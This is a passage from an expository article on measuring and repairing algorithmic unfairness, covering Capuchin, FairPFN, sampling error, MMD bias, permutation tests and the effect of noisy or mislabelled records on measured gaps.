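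In the Adult experiment, sex was the sensitive attribute, marital status was inadmissible, and features such as education, occupation and working hours were admissible. Salimi and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier and tested them by five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest, then repeating until each fifth had been used for testing. The partial repair removed almost 50% of the measured bias and lowered accuracy by only 1%.

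Dropping sex and marital status altogether reduced bias by a similar amount but lowered accuracy much more. According to the paper, classifiers trained on the repaired data were more accurate because the repair was only approximate and left some dependence they could use. In perfectly repaired data, sex and marital status would add no predictive information beyond the admissible features, so including them could not improve accuracy.

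The 50% reduction is also in a bias measure that compares the odds of a positive prediction for men and women with the same admissible attributes, not in an interventional gap. In the example above, the odds of a high income before the repair are 36/24 for men and 9/31 for women, a ratio of about 5.2. This measure has the same weakness as comparing admission rates within departments, which earlier made College II look unfair when it wasn't. The odds measure was a sensible choice for data without a causal graph, but nobody can convert the result into the measures that the penalty papers use.

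Capuchin repairs only the training data, so the classifier later assesses people on their original features. In tests on the Adult dataset, the remaining bias generally favoured women and in most cases was not statistically significant.

### Pre-training on simulated causal models

All of these methods ask the developer for a graph, or at least for a list of admissible attributes. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *FairPFN*, try to do without either. FairPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, but it works on tables of data. It learns about bias from artificial data sets in which the programmers know every causal effect:

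1. The program draws a random structural causal model with a yes-or-no sensitive attribute that has no causes.
2. It generates a data set of people with features and outcomes, both of which A may affect.
3. It deletes the arrows out of A and generates the outcomes again. These are the "fair" outcomes.
4. The transformer sees the biased data for some of the people, and only A and the features for the others.
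5. It predicts outcomes for those others, and training penalises its distance from their fair outcomes.

Robertson and colleagues repeated this for about 1.5 million random models, which took three days on one graphics card. A user then gives the trained model a real data set and says which column is the sensitive attribute, and the model returns predictions without further training. In effect, it averages over the causal models that could have produced the data, giving more weight to those that fit the data well and were common in its training.

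This training should shrink the mean gap. If the causal model were known, the ideal prediction would be the average fair outcome for people with the same A and the same features. Averaging these predictions over everyone with A = a gives that group's average fair outcome, which is the same for both groups because A doesn't influence fair outcomes. The spread of predictions can still differ between groups, for example if the features are more informative about men than about women.

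Robertson and colleagues report strong results for both fairness and accuracy, compared with other methods, on causal models they built by hand and on real data. The real-data results are harder to interpret, because measuring a causal effect there again requires assuming a causal model.

Several graphs may fit the same data, and FairPFN cannot avoid this problem. It assumes that nothing affects A, which rules out many of those graphs. The assumption is reasonable in some cases where A is sex, but it is wrong for registered disability in the university example, where the model would presumably treat the 0.08 that comes from age as an effect of disability. When A has no causes and shares no hidden causes with other variables, measuring the gap needs no graph. In that case, FairPFN adds a way to remove the gap while keeping useful information from the features.

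### Accuracy when past outcomes are biased

Except in the training of FairPFN, accuracy so far has meant agreement with recorded outcomes. If those records are biased, a predictor's measured accuracy can fall even as its predictions get closer to the truth.

Suppose women in the hiring example perform as well as men with the same strength and training, so the supervisors' 2-point deduction is pure prejudice. True performance is then 0.5S + 3E. The table shows the average squared error of the predictors trained with the penalty λ × gap.

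| λ | Gap against women | Error against supervisors' ratings | Error against true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

Every increase in λ makes the predictor less accurate against the ratings, but among the values in the table, λ = 1 predicts true performance best. That predictor, 0.5S + 3E − 1, ranks all applicants correctly and ignores gender. Its remaining gap of 4 points comes entirely from strength. Raising λ above 1 makes the predictor less accurate by both standards, so the employer would need some other reason to do it, such as thinking that strength should not count.

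An employer who had only the ratings could not produce the last column, because the data do not show whether the supervisors took 2 points off out of prejudice or because of a real difference in work that the other variables miss. For the same reason, readers cannot tell from a published trade-off curve how much real accuracy a predictor loses when it is made fairer.

The Adult data have a problem of this kind. Salimi and colleagues point out that the income column gives household income for married people, and that the data contain more married men than married women. A predictor can therefore look accurate by counting wives' earnings as their husbands' income. If a fairness method prevents this, the predictor's AUC may fall even as its estimates of personal income improve. All the accuracy results for Adult in this section share this flaw.

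Some recorded differences are accurate, though. Suppose disabled students really fail a course more often because its materials are hard for them to use. A university that uses its predictions to decide whom to admit has a good case for removing the gap. But if it uses them to decide who gets extra tutoring, a predictor trained to have no gap would understate disabled students' risk of failing, and some would miss out on help they need.

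## How sample size affects the measured gap

In several of the training experiments, the spread between runs was larger than the difference between methods. Even for a single trained predictor, the measured gap depends on which people happen to be in the data. The university example avoids this problem by using averages, such as 35 predicted passes among the 50 younger students with a disability. In a real class, that number could easily be 31 or 39 by chance.

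### The samples behind one score

One fairness score can depend on several samples. In their school experiment, Zuo and colleagues used 395 real records for the causal graph, 395 artificial students of each sex for training and validation, and 39 real students for testing. A large sample at one stage cannot make up for a small one at another.

With too few records to learn the causal graph correctly, the auditor may adjust for the wrong variables, and the usual confidence intervals do not account for this error. Suppose a program misses the link between age and disability in the class of 1,000. The auditor therefore adjusts for nothing, measures a gap of 0.18 and calculates a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.25, which excludes the true gap of 0.10.

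The records used to fit the weights or feature models matter in a different way, because their random errors carry over into the gap. Simulation can hide this. Take the version of the university's predictor that uses age and late work, where late work lowers the chance of a predicted pass by 0.5. An auditor finds that 30% of the 250 students with a disability hand in their work late, against 10% of the other 750, and simulates a million students under each intervention. The simulated gap is 0.10, give or take 0.001. But the two rates of late work still come from 1,000 real students, so the standard error is really

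0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 250 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 750) = 0.015,

and the 95% interval is 0.07 to 0.13. Simulating more students removes only the error that the simulation itself added.

The size of the test set can mislead too, if only a few of the people in it count towards the measure. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) describes a classifier that predicts people's occupations. With samples of 10,000 and 20,000 people, some gender gaps for surgeons and physicians changed sign from one sample to the next. The test sets for these samples contained only 41 and 115 predicted surgeons. (The researchers also varied the size of the training set, so some of the instability probably came from the classifier itself.)

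### The standard error of the university's gap

The standard error of an estimate is how much it typically varies from sample to sample. If the true rate of yes predictions is p, the rate measured in a sample of n people has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The university's adjusted gap combines four such rates. Each age group is half of the class, so the auditor multiplies each variance by 0.5² = 0.25 and adds the results.

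| Students | Number | Predicted pass rate | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or under, no disability | 450 | 0.8 | 0.00009 |
| Over 50, no disability | 300 | 0.6 | 0.00020 |
| 50 or under, disability | 50 | 0.7 | 0.00105 |
| Over 50, disability | 200 | 0.5 | 0.00031 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 0.00165 |

The standard error is the square root of the total, 0.041. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a measured gap of 0.10 has an interval from 0.02 to 0.18. With 250 students in the same proportions, the standard error doubles to 0.081 and the interval widens to −0.06 to 0.26, which includes zero. This calculation treats the age shares as fixed, but sampling them as well would make little difference because the true gap is the same at both ages.

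The 50 younger students with a disability are 5% of the class and account for 64% of the variance. If the university found records for 50 more students like them, and still averaged over the original age shares, the standard error would fall to 0.034. It would need about 470 more students chosen at random to get the same reduction.

Weighting makes the shortage visible in another way. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision. Among students with a disability, the 50 younger ones have a weight of 10 and the 200 older ones a weight of 2.5, which gives

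1000² / (50 × 10² + 200 × 2.5²) = 160.

So these 250 students are worth about 160. The 750 students without a disability have more even weights and are worth about 720.

An auditor who can see predicted probabilities should use them instead of yes-or-no predictions. In the version with late work, this lowers the standard error from 0.041 to 0.019, a reduction that would otherwise require a class more than four times as large. This only helps if the auditor wants to measure the gap in average probability. If the university applies a cut-off to the probabilities, the gap in its decisions could be quite different.

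Gaps detected in small samples are also exaggerated. When the true gap is 0.10, the interval excludes zero about 69% of the time for a class of 1,000 and about 23% of the time for a class of 250. In the smaller class, the interval can exclude zero only if the estimate is at least 0.16 in either direction, so an auditor who reports only statistically significant gaps will overstate the true gap by more than half. The university would need about 1,300 students for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.10, and about 32,000 for a gap of 0.02.

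### Why a fair predictor rarely scores zero

Suppose disability has no effect on the predictions and the standard error is still 0.041. The measured gap is then positive in about half of all samples and negative in the other half, with an average of zero. Papers usually report its absolute value, which cannot be negative, so the errors no longer cancel. The average absolute gap is

0.041 × √(2/π) = 0.032.

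A true gap of 0.02 would be measured as 0.036 on average. This upward bias nearly disappears when the true gap is several times the standard error, so it matters most for predictors that are close to fair.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel distance between two sets of predictions, has a similar bias. The usual estimate of MMD² averages the similarity over all pairs of people, including each person paired with themselves. A Gaussian kernel gives these self-pairs a similarity of 1. Let the two groups have m and n people, let their predictions come from the same distribution, and let κ be the average similarity of two independent predictions.

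1. The first group has m² pairs, of which m are self-pairs with similarity 1. The other m(m − 1) have an average similarity of κ.
2. The expected average within that group is therefore [m + m(m − 1)κ] / m² = κ + (1 − κ)/m.
3. In the same way, the expected average within the second group is κ + (1 − κ)/n.
4. Pairs between the groups never match a person with themselves, so their expected average is κ.

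The estimate adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third, so its expected value is

(1/m + 1/n)(1 − κ).

This is above zero even though the distributions are identical. With κ = 0.5, it is 0.001 for two groups of 1,000 and 0.05 for groups of 19 and 20, the numbers of female and male students in Zuo and colleagues' test set. With a very narrow kernel, a real difference of 16 percentage points in yes-or-no predictions would also produce an MMD² of 0.05.

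This formula may explain why, in their results, the unfairness of the predictor that uses only non-descendants of sex approached zero on the training data. The training data, which they also used for scoring because the test set was so small, had about 316 artificial students of each sex. With κ = 0.5, the bias for groups of that size is 0.003, about a sixteenth of the bias on the test set, so a perfectly fair predictor would look much fairer on the training data than on the test data.

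For weighted estimates, the effective sample sizes roughly replace m and n. This can matter during training, when programs often estimate the penalty from small batches. For example, a batch of 256 students from the university would have effective group sizes of about 41 and 184, which makes MMD² too high by 0.015 when κ = 0.5. The predictor can lower this part of the penalty by giving everybody similar predictions, since that raises κ, but it then loses accuracy without becoming fairer.

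### Taking the largest of several gaps

Comparing more groups increases the bias in the measured gap. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 50% chance of a positive prediction. If the auditor splits them into two equal groups, the measured rates differ by 0.025 on average. With ten equal groups, the highest and lowest rates differ by 0.15 on average, and with 20 they differ by 0.26.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the range and the variance. In simulations with 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 equal groups, all six overestimated this variation on average, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model is less fair across languages than across age groups, only because the data contain more languages.

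Taking the largest gap over several possible causal graphs has the same effect, but usually a weaker one. Suppose the true gap is zero under each of three adjustment sets, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.041. The largest absolute estimate would average 0.054 if the errors were independent and 0.032 if they were identical. In practice, the average falls between these values because the estimates all use the same people. A worst-case score slightly above zero is therefore weak evidence of unfairness under any of the graphs.

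### Unbiased estimates and bootstrap intervals

The simplest correction for MMD² is to leave out the self-pairs and divide by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1) instead of m² and n². *FastMMD* (2014) takes this unbiased estimate from Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) and gives a formula for converting the biased estimate into it. When the distributions match, the unbiased estimate averages zero, so it is often negative. Rounding negative values up to zero or taking absolute values brings back the upward bias.

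Correcting the bias does not remove the random error. For groups of 19 and 20 with yes-or-no predictions, a 50% positive rate and a very narrow kernel, the correction subtracts about 0.05, but the corrected estimate still has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A single score from such a small test set is therefore a very imprecise estimate of the gap.

Analysts often use the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain a score is. They draw a new sample of the same size from the original records, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the scores as an interval. Unless they refit the weights on each new sample, and relearn the graph if it came from the data, the interval will leave out error from those steps.

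Lum and colleagues found that these bootstrap intervals can fail completely for scores that are biased upwards. They measured the variance in performance between 100 groups, with 5,000 people in total. Their first correction subtracted the variance expected from sampling error alone. But each bootstrap sample is drawn at random from data that already contain random error, so its group rates have about twice the sampling variance. A second correction accounts for this. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true value in 1,000 simulations.

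| Groups | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, same performance | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Different sizes, same performance | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Same size, different performance | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different sizes, different performance | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the intervals from the first two methods never included zero. The researchers then trained a classifier on the Adult census data and compared how often it correctly identified high earners in different groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age, but with both corrections the intervals included zero.

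The bootstrap works better for a signed difference between two large groups, which has no such upward bias, but it still fails when a group is tiny. Suppose the records contain only five younger students with a disability, whose true pass rate is 0.7. The predictor has a 17% chance of passing all five. If it does, every bootstrap sample will give them a pass rate of exactly 1, so the bootstrap will show no uncertainty about the rate. The variance formula p(1 − p)/n fails in the same way, because it gives zero.

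### Permutation tests

A permutation test checks whether a score is larger than chance alone would make it. To compare two groups of predictions, the auditor pools them, then repeatedly shuffles the group labels and recalculates MMD². The auditor rejects the hypothesis that the groups have the same distribution if the real score is among the largest 5% of all the scores, counting the real one. The upward bias doesn't distort the test because the shuffled scores have it too.

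If the two distributions are the same, every ordering of the pooled sample is equally likely. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that the permutation test therefore limits false alarms to the chosen rate at any sample size. The alternative is to derive the distribution MMD² would have if the two distributions were the same, which depends on quantities that are often hard to find. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) describes permutation as usually faster and more effective. *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (2025) describes a quicker approximation that fits a gamma distribution to the biased estimate.

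Ordinary shuffling gives wrong answers when something affects both A and the prediction. For example, the university's predictor that uses age but not disability has an observed gap of 0.08 and an interventional gap of zero. Shuffling the disability labels across the whole class also breaks the link between disability and age, so any gap in the shuffled classes is due to chance. A test of the observed gap would wrongly flag this predictor in about two-thirds of classes of 1,000.

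Adjusting the score for age is not enough, because the shuffled data would still lack the link between age and disability. The auditor can preserve that link by shuffling only among students of the same age group. *Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects* takes this approach, shuffling among people who have the same probability of each value of A. Exact matches become rare when there are many adjustment variables. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) instead describes redrawing each person's A at random, using the probability that a fitted model gives for someone with their characteristics. The quality of the test then depends on the quality of that model.

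Tests based on shuffling can be slow if the auditor has to refit models after every shuffle. *An Efficient Doubly-Robust Test for the Kernel Treatment Effect* (2023) presents a test that needs no shuffling. It uses a doubly robust estimate whose distribution is known for large samples when the two outcome distributions are equal, and it can detect differences in spread or shape as well as in the average.

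None of these tests measures how large a gap is. As the sample grows, an MMD test will eventually reject equality if the two distributions differ at all. In the earlier example, where the photograph ratings were 73% and 73.5%, a standard test on yes-or-no ratings has a 50% chance of rejecting equality with about 60,000 photographs of each sex.

### Tests that allow a tolerance

Fu and colleagues therefore test whether the gap is larger than a tolerance ε, which the user chooses. They use their normalised version of MMD², leaving out self-pairs, and conclude that a model is unfair if the score exceeds

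ε + 1.645σ / √m.

Here m is the number of predictions under each intervention, σ measures how much the score varies, and 1.645 limits the false-alarm rate to 5%. As m grows, the threshold falls towards ε. In this set-up, the intervention changes the sensitive attribute and holds the model's other inputs fixed, so the test would miss any influence the attribute has through other features, such as late work.

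Under this test, a model counts as fair unless the data show otherwise, so an unfair model is more likely to pass when the sample is small. Suppose an auditor applies the same rule to the university's pass rates, with a tolerance of 0.05. In a class of 250, the threshold is 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.081 = 0.18. The predictor's true gap of 0.10 is twice the tolerance, yet the predictor would pass about 85% of the time.

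A regulator could reverse the presumption and approve a predictor only if the data show that its gap is within the tolerance. The estimate would then have to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the limits of −0.05 and 0.05. With 1,000 students, 1.645 standard errors is 0.067, so no predictor could pass, however fair. The university would need at least about 1,800 students for an estimate of zero to pass. This is probably the better rule for a high-stakes predictor, but some institutions will never have enough records to meet it.

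### Groups too small to test

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, choose between two kinds of interval according to the size of the group. They count the favourable and unfavourable predictions inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the ordinary interval based on the standard error. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian interval, which combines the counts with a prior distribution that treats all rates as equally plausible.

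For the five students who all pass, this Bayesian method gives a 95% interval of 0.54 to almost 1 for their pass rate, whereas the bootstrap gives exactly 1. Even the 50 younger students in the class of 1,000 would need the Bayesian version, because only 15 of them fail. However, the prior strongly influences results for very small groups. The test also compares groups as observed, so when age affects disability, the auditor would have to apply it within each age group.

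Ferrara and colleagues also work out when a group is too small for any result to count as significant. If a predictor rejects 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six rejections to show a disadvantage at the 5% level. If it rejects half, the same group needs nine. If it rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members to show a disadvantage, even if all of them are rejected. A selective employer or university could therefore reject every applicant from a small minority without failing the test.

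*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) proposes another test, MATCH, for whether a small group's score reflects more than sampling variation. Better tests can stop auditors from making unjustified claims, but they do not add evidence. In the case studies in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), the uncertainty for small groups was often too large to support definite conclusions about unfairness. Leaving small groups out of the audit is also a poor solution because, as Lum and colleagues point out, it can further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

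### Sample size and FairPFN

Small samples can make a predictor less fair, as well as making its gap harder to measure. Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN, a transformer that tries to remove the influence of A without a causal graph, on 600 simulated data sets of 100 to 10,000 people. They knew the true equations, so they could calculate how much A still affected the predictions. The remaining effects clustered more tightly around zero in larger data sets. The worst cases reached about 0.2 in either direction and came mainly from data sets with fewer than 250 people. The researchers attribute this to FairPFN needing enough data to distinguish a causal effect from noise.

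These were effects that FairPFN had failed to remove or had overcorrected, not errors in measuring a fair predictor. A user with real data would have trouble telling such effects from measurement error. In a class of 200 like the university's, the standard error of the gap is 0.09, so a remaining effect of 0.2 would be just over two standard errors from zero.

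## How noise and recording errors affect the measured gap

Collecting more records reduces random sampling error, but it doesn't correct records that are wrong. "Noise" can mean natural differences between people, errors in their recorded features, errors in the recorded sensitive attribute, or errors in the outcomes that a predictor learns from. Some of these change the predictor's true interventional gap, while others only distort the auditor's estimate of it.

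| Kind of noise | Effect on the true gap | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural variation in features | Leaves the mean gap alone in simple cases, but changes other distances | Less precise |
| Errors in recorded features | Changes it if the predictor uses those features | Biased if the auditor adjusts for them |
| Errors in the recorded sensitive attribute | Changes it if the predictor or its training uses the record | Usually too small, sometimes too large |
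| Errors in training labels | Changes it, because the predictor learns something different | None |

### Natural variation in the features

If a predictor outputs a single feature X = A + noise, where the noise is normal with mean zero, then changing the sensitive attribute A from 0 to 1 raises everyone's prediction by 1, however large the noise is. But the shift is easier to see when the noise is small, because people with the same A then have similar predictions.

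| | Noise with standard deviation 1.5 | Noise with standard deviation 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 1 | 1 |
| Mean gap in units of the noise | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Largest difference across cut-offs | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| MMD, bandwidth 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Paired difference, same noise for each person | 1 | 1 |

The distance between the distributions really does fall in the third and fourth rows. But a developer could produce the same fall by adding random numbers to every score, which would not help the group with the lower average. An auditor who reports MMD should therefore also report the mean gap.

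Li and colleagues ran their simulations with noise drawn from N(0, γ), at γ = 1.5 and γ = 2.5. Their unfairness score is the paired difference, so noise should affect it mainly through what the predictor learns. The table gives their results for a model with every feature and for one without A. In this notation γ is usually the variance, and if so, the second row of the table would read 0.82 and 0.63.

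| Variables | All features, noise 1.5 | All features, noise 2.5 | A deleted, noise 1.5 | A deleted, noise 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.195 ± 0.232 | 0.185 ± 0.189 | 0.150 ± 0.208 | 0.065 ± 0.094 |
| 20 | 0.095 ± 0.128 | 0.150 ± 0.425 | 0.058 ± 0.095 | 0.062 ± 0.126 |
| 30 | 0.063 ± 0.083 | 0.075 ± 0.087 | 0.050 ± 0.076 | 0.032 ± 0.043 |
| 40 | 0.067 ± 0.113 | 0.110 ± 0.183 | 0.043 ± 0.066 | 0.041 ± 0.079 |

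With 10 variables, unfairness fell as noise increased, especially for the model without A. With 20 variables, the full model became less fair as noise increased. Every spread is larger than its average, so these results don't support a general rule about noise and unfairness.

At all four sizes, deleting A removed more of the unfairness at the higher noise setting (between 57% and 65%) than at the lower one (between 21% and 39%), probably because noise makes the other features worse proxies for A. Suppose that the outcome depends only on A, half of the people have A = 1, and a regression has to predict the outcome from X = A + noise. The regression gives X a weight of 0.10 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 and 0.04 when the standard deviation is 2.5, and its gap equals that weight. A regression that can also use A has a gap of 1 in both cases.

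Robertson and colleagues sorted their simulated data sets into five groups by the amount of noise. As noise increased, the sensitive attribute A had less effect on an ordinary model's predictions, while its remaining effect on FairPFN's predictions stayed about the same. They suggest that noise may obscure causal effects. But because their outcomes are yes or no, the added noise probably shrank the effect itself. For example, if an outcome is positive whenever A + noise exceeds 0.5, changing A from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a positive outcome by 0.68 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 0.38 when the standard deviation is 1.

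### Errors in recorded features

A predictor uses an applicant's recorded strength score, which can differ from their actual strength. Errors made by the testing machine are part of the route from gender to the prediction, and they can change the true gap. Suppose the machine's handle is too big for many women and lowers women's scores by 2 points on average. The gap of the hiring predictor 0.5S + 3E then rises from 4 points to 5, although nobody's strength has changed. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of measuring job stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave.

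Random errors that are equally common in both sexes leave the mean gap at 4 as long as the formula stays the same. Retraining can change the formula. Suppose supervisors rate people fairly, so that the true rating is 0.5S + 3E, and the strength score varies with a standard deviation of 4 among people of the same sex and training. With accurate scores, a regression gives gender no weight. If the machine adds random errors that also have a standard deviation of 4, the regression becomes

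Ŷ = 0.25S* + 4.25E − 2A + a constant,

where S* is the recorded score. The total gap is still 0.25 × 8 + 2 = 4 points, but half of it now comes directly from gender. An unreliable score tells the regression less about an applicant's strength, so it relies more on the average for the applicant's sex. If strength is admissible, the gap with strength fixed has risen from zero to 2 points, even though the supervisors were fair and the machine treated both sexes alike. Deleting gender would reduce the total gap to 2.7 points.

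*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) adjusts an existing model's predictions using a proxy variable, and tests two kinds of error in that proxy. Unfairness stayed below 0.05 when the errors were random and unrelated to the sensitive attribute. When the proxy absorbed bias from other features, unfairness rose in proportion to the amount absorbed, then levelled off.

Random errors in an adjustment variable can leave some of the bias in the estimated gap. In the university example, adjusting for correctly recorded age reduces the gap from 0.18 to its true value of 0.10. If the auditor's file puts 10% of students in the wrong age group at random, the students with a disability who are recorded as younger include some older ones, who have a lower pass rate. The adjusted gap is then 0.135, which means more than 40% of the bias remains. With 20% in the wrong group, the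 adjusted gap is 0.157.

Here the predictor receives each student's correct age, or uses other features that depend on it. If it used the same faulty age field as the auditor and nothing else related to age, adjusting for that field would remove all the bias, because age could affect the prediction only through the field. An auditor should therefore adjust for the values the predictor received, even if a more accurate source exists, and then check whether age could affect the prediction in any other way.

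### Errors in the recorded sensitive attribute

People may leave a disability off a form, or a clerk may tick the wrong box. Each recorded group is then a mixture. Let r₀ and r₁ be the true rates of positive predictions for A = 0 and A = 1, and let q₀ and q₁ be the shares of the two recorded groups that have the correct label. If the errors are random among people with the same A, the measured rates are:

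Recorded A = 0: q₀r₀ + (1 − q₀)r₁

Recorded A = 1: q₁r₁ + (1 − q₁)r₀

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × (r₀ − r₁).

Errors in recording the sensitive attribute A can shrink the measured gap, a result that *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) credits to Aigner (1973). For example, suppose the true gap is 0.10, the two groups are the same size, and the records have the wrong value of A for 10% of each group. Then 10% of each recorded group belongs to the other group, so the measured gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the true gap, or 0.08.

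If only 5% of people belong to the minority, the same error rate shrinks the measured gap much more. Among 1,000 people, the records correctly identify 45 of the 50 minority members but also list 95 of the other 950 people as minority members. Only 32% of those recorded as minority members are recorded correctly, compared with 99% of those recorded as majority members. The gap is therefore multiplied by 0.32, which gives a measured gap of about 0.03. An auditor can't tell how much the gap has shrunk from a data supplier's promise of "90% accuracy" alone.

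The whole distributions mix in the same way, so maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a fixed bandwidth shrinks by the same factor, and MMD² shrinks by the square of that factor. The minority's MMD² would be a tenth of its true value.

The calculation also requires that A has no causes and that the predictor does not use the recorded value of A. If A does have causes, the formula can still be applied within each level of the adjustment set. For example, if 10% of the university's disability records are wrong, the factor is 0.49 for younger students, few of whom have a disability, and 0.79 for older ones, and the adjusted gap falls from 0.10 to 0.06.

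When a predictor uses recorded disability, comparing the recorded groups can overstate the effect of disability itself. Suppose the predictor lowers the pass rate by 0.10 for anyone whose record shows a disability, and disability affects nothing except the record. The recorded groups then differ by 0.10, which is the effect of the record. But having a disability raises the chance of such a record only from 0.1 to 0.9, so disability itself lowers the pass rate by 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08.

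Non-random errors can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose 500 students with a disability have a predicted pass rate of 0.6, 500 without one have a rate of 0.7, and 50 of the students with a disability never register it.

| Which 50 students do not register | Measured gap |
|---|---|
| A random 50 | 0.09 against registered students |
| 50 whom the predictor passes | 0.17 against registered students |
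| 50 whom the predictor fails | 0.03 in favour of registered students |

Farahat found selective errors of this kind in a study of pay that used a language model to label which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it found, because they tended to have long descriptions that mentioned remote work only once. This made the estimated pay gap nearly 40% too small. When Farahat kept the number of missed jobs the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared. In 200 samples as large as the original, the 95% confidence interval never contained the true value, and more data would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

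Errors in A can also make a trained predictor less fair, because a fairness penalty acts only on the measured gap. *FairSplit* (2026) tests a training method on photographs of faces, where an ordinary model had a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points. The method reduced the gap to 28.3 points when 10% of the sensitive labels were flipped, but did not reduce it when 30% were flipped. When 30% of the labels were removed instead, the method still reduced the gap to 28.0 points. A developer who can tell which labels are unreliable may therefore get a fairer model by deleting them.

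### Attributes inferred from names and postcodes

American lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, so regulators and researchers often infer it. A common method combines how common a person's name is in each racial group with the racial makeup of the area where they live. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested this method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Of the people it labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black, and 86% of those it labelled white had reported being white.

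They then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. Holding the driver's record, credit and car fixed is much like fixing admissible attributes. The table shows how many more dollars per month each group pays than white voters. The middle column shows what the gap would be if the errors only mixed the groups.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
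|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |

Mixing should have reduced the gap for Black voters by about a third, but the gap based on inferred race was 29% too large. The gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters were too small. The method makes more errors in postcodes where one group is unusually common, and those postcodes also tend to have unusual premiums. For example, it is more likely to label a white person "Black" if they live in a mostly Black area, and that person also pays the area's premium. After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still larger with inferred race (2.27) than with reported race (1.74).

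Errors in inferred race labels would affect an interventional estimate as well as a gap between observed groups. Xin and colleagues cite studies of lending that found both overestimates and underestimates of the gap, so an auditor cannot assume that a gap based on inferred race understates the true one.

Using an inferred attribute to make a predictor fair is also unreliable. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) corrected predictions by treating each person's estimated group as the real one, and the original gap between the real groups remained. Each estimated group contains people from different real groups, so predictions can match exactly across the estimated groups and still differ between the real ones. Their method uses the probability that a person belongs to each group instead of a single guess, and it can also take a noisy record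 of the attribute as another feature.

### Errors in training labels

The interventional gap compares predictions, so an auditor can measure it without knowing the true outcomes. Errors in the outcomes used for training still matter because they change the predictor. If a random 10% of yes-or-no outcomes are recorded wrongly, a predictor that fits them well will predict 0.1 + 0.8p where the true probability is p. Its mean gap shrinks by a fifth, but decisions made with a cut-off of 0.5 stay the same.

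Errors that affect one group more than another can create a gap between the groups. Suppose men and women each succeed in a job 60% of the time, but the employer wrongly records a fifth of the successful women as failures. A predictor that uses only gender learns a success probability of 0.60 for men and 0.48 for women. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts every man and rejects every woman.

Deleting gender from a model's inputs prevents its predictions from depending on gender if no other feature acts as a proxy for it. In simulations of biased lending records, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that a model without the sensitive attribute showed no dependence on it. Fairness constraints that compare predictions with the recorded outcomes failed because they relied on the same biased labels.

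Measures that use labels can show a model becoming fairer when it is becoming less fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) examines models that trace the outlines of objects, and compares their accuracy for different groups. When the share of corrupted labels in one data set rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against those labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap measured against correct labels rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. The interventional gap avoids this problem, but a gap of zero doesn't show whether the predictions are right.

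### Corrections and the data they need

If errors in A are random, the auditor can correct the measured gap by dividing it by q₀ + q₁ − 1. Estimating q₀ and q₁ requires checking a sample from both recorded groups. Checking only the smaller group, such as students with a registered disability, cannot reveal how many students with a disability never registered. In Farahat's data, 95% of the postings that the model labelled remote really were remote, so checking only those postings would have made the labels look excellent.

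Dividing gives the wrong answer when errors are selective. Farahat instead compares the recorded and true values in the checked sample, within groups of similar records, and uses the differences to correct the full data. The people checking the records should not see the outcome. One reader's judgements about remote work varied with pay about three times as steeply when the salaries were visible as when they were hidden, although the evidence for this difference is only suggestive. The reference data also need checking. Most of the postings that the model seemed to have wrongly labelled remote were in fact remote, and the employers' entries were wrong.

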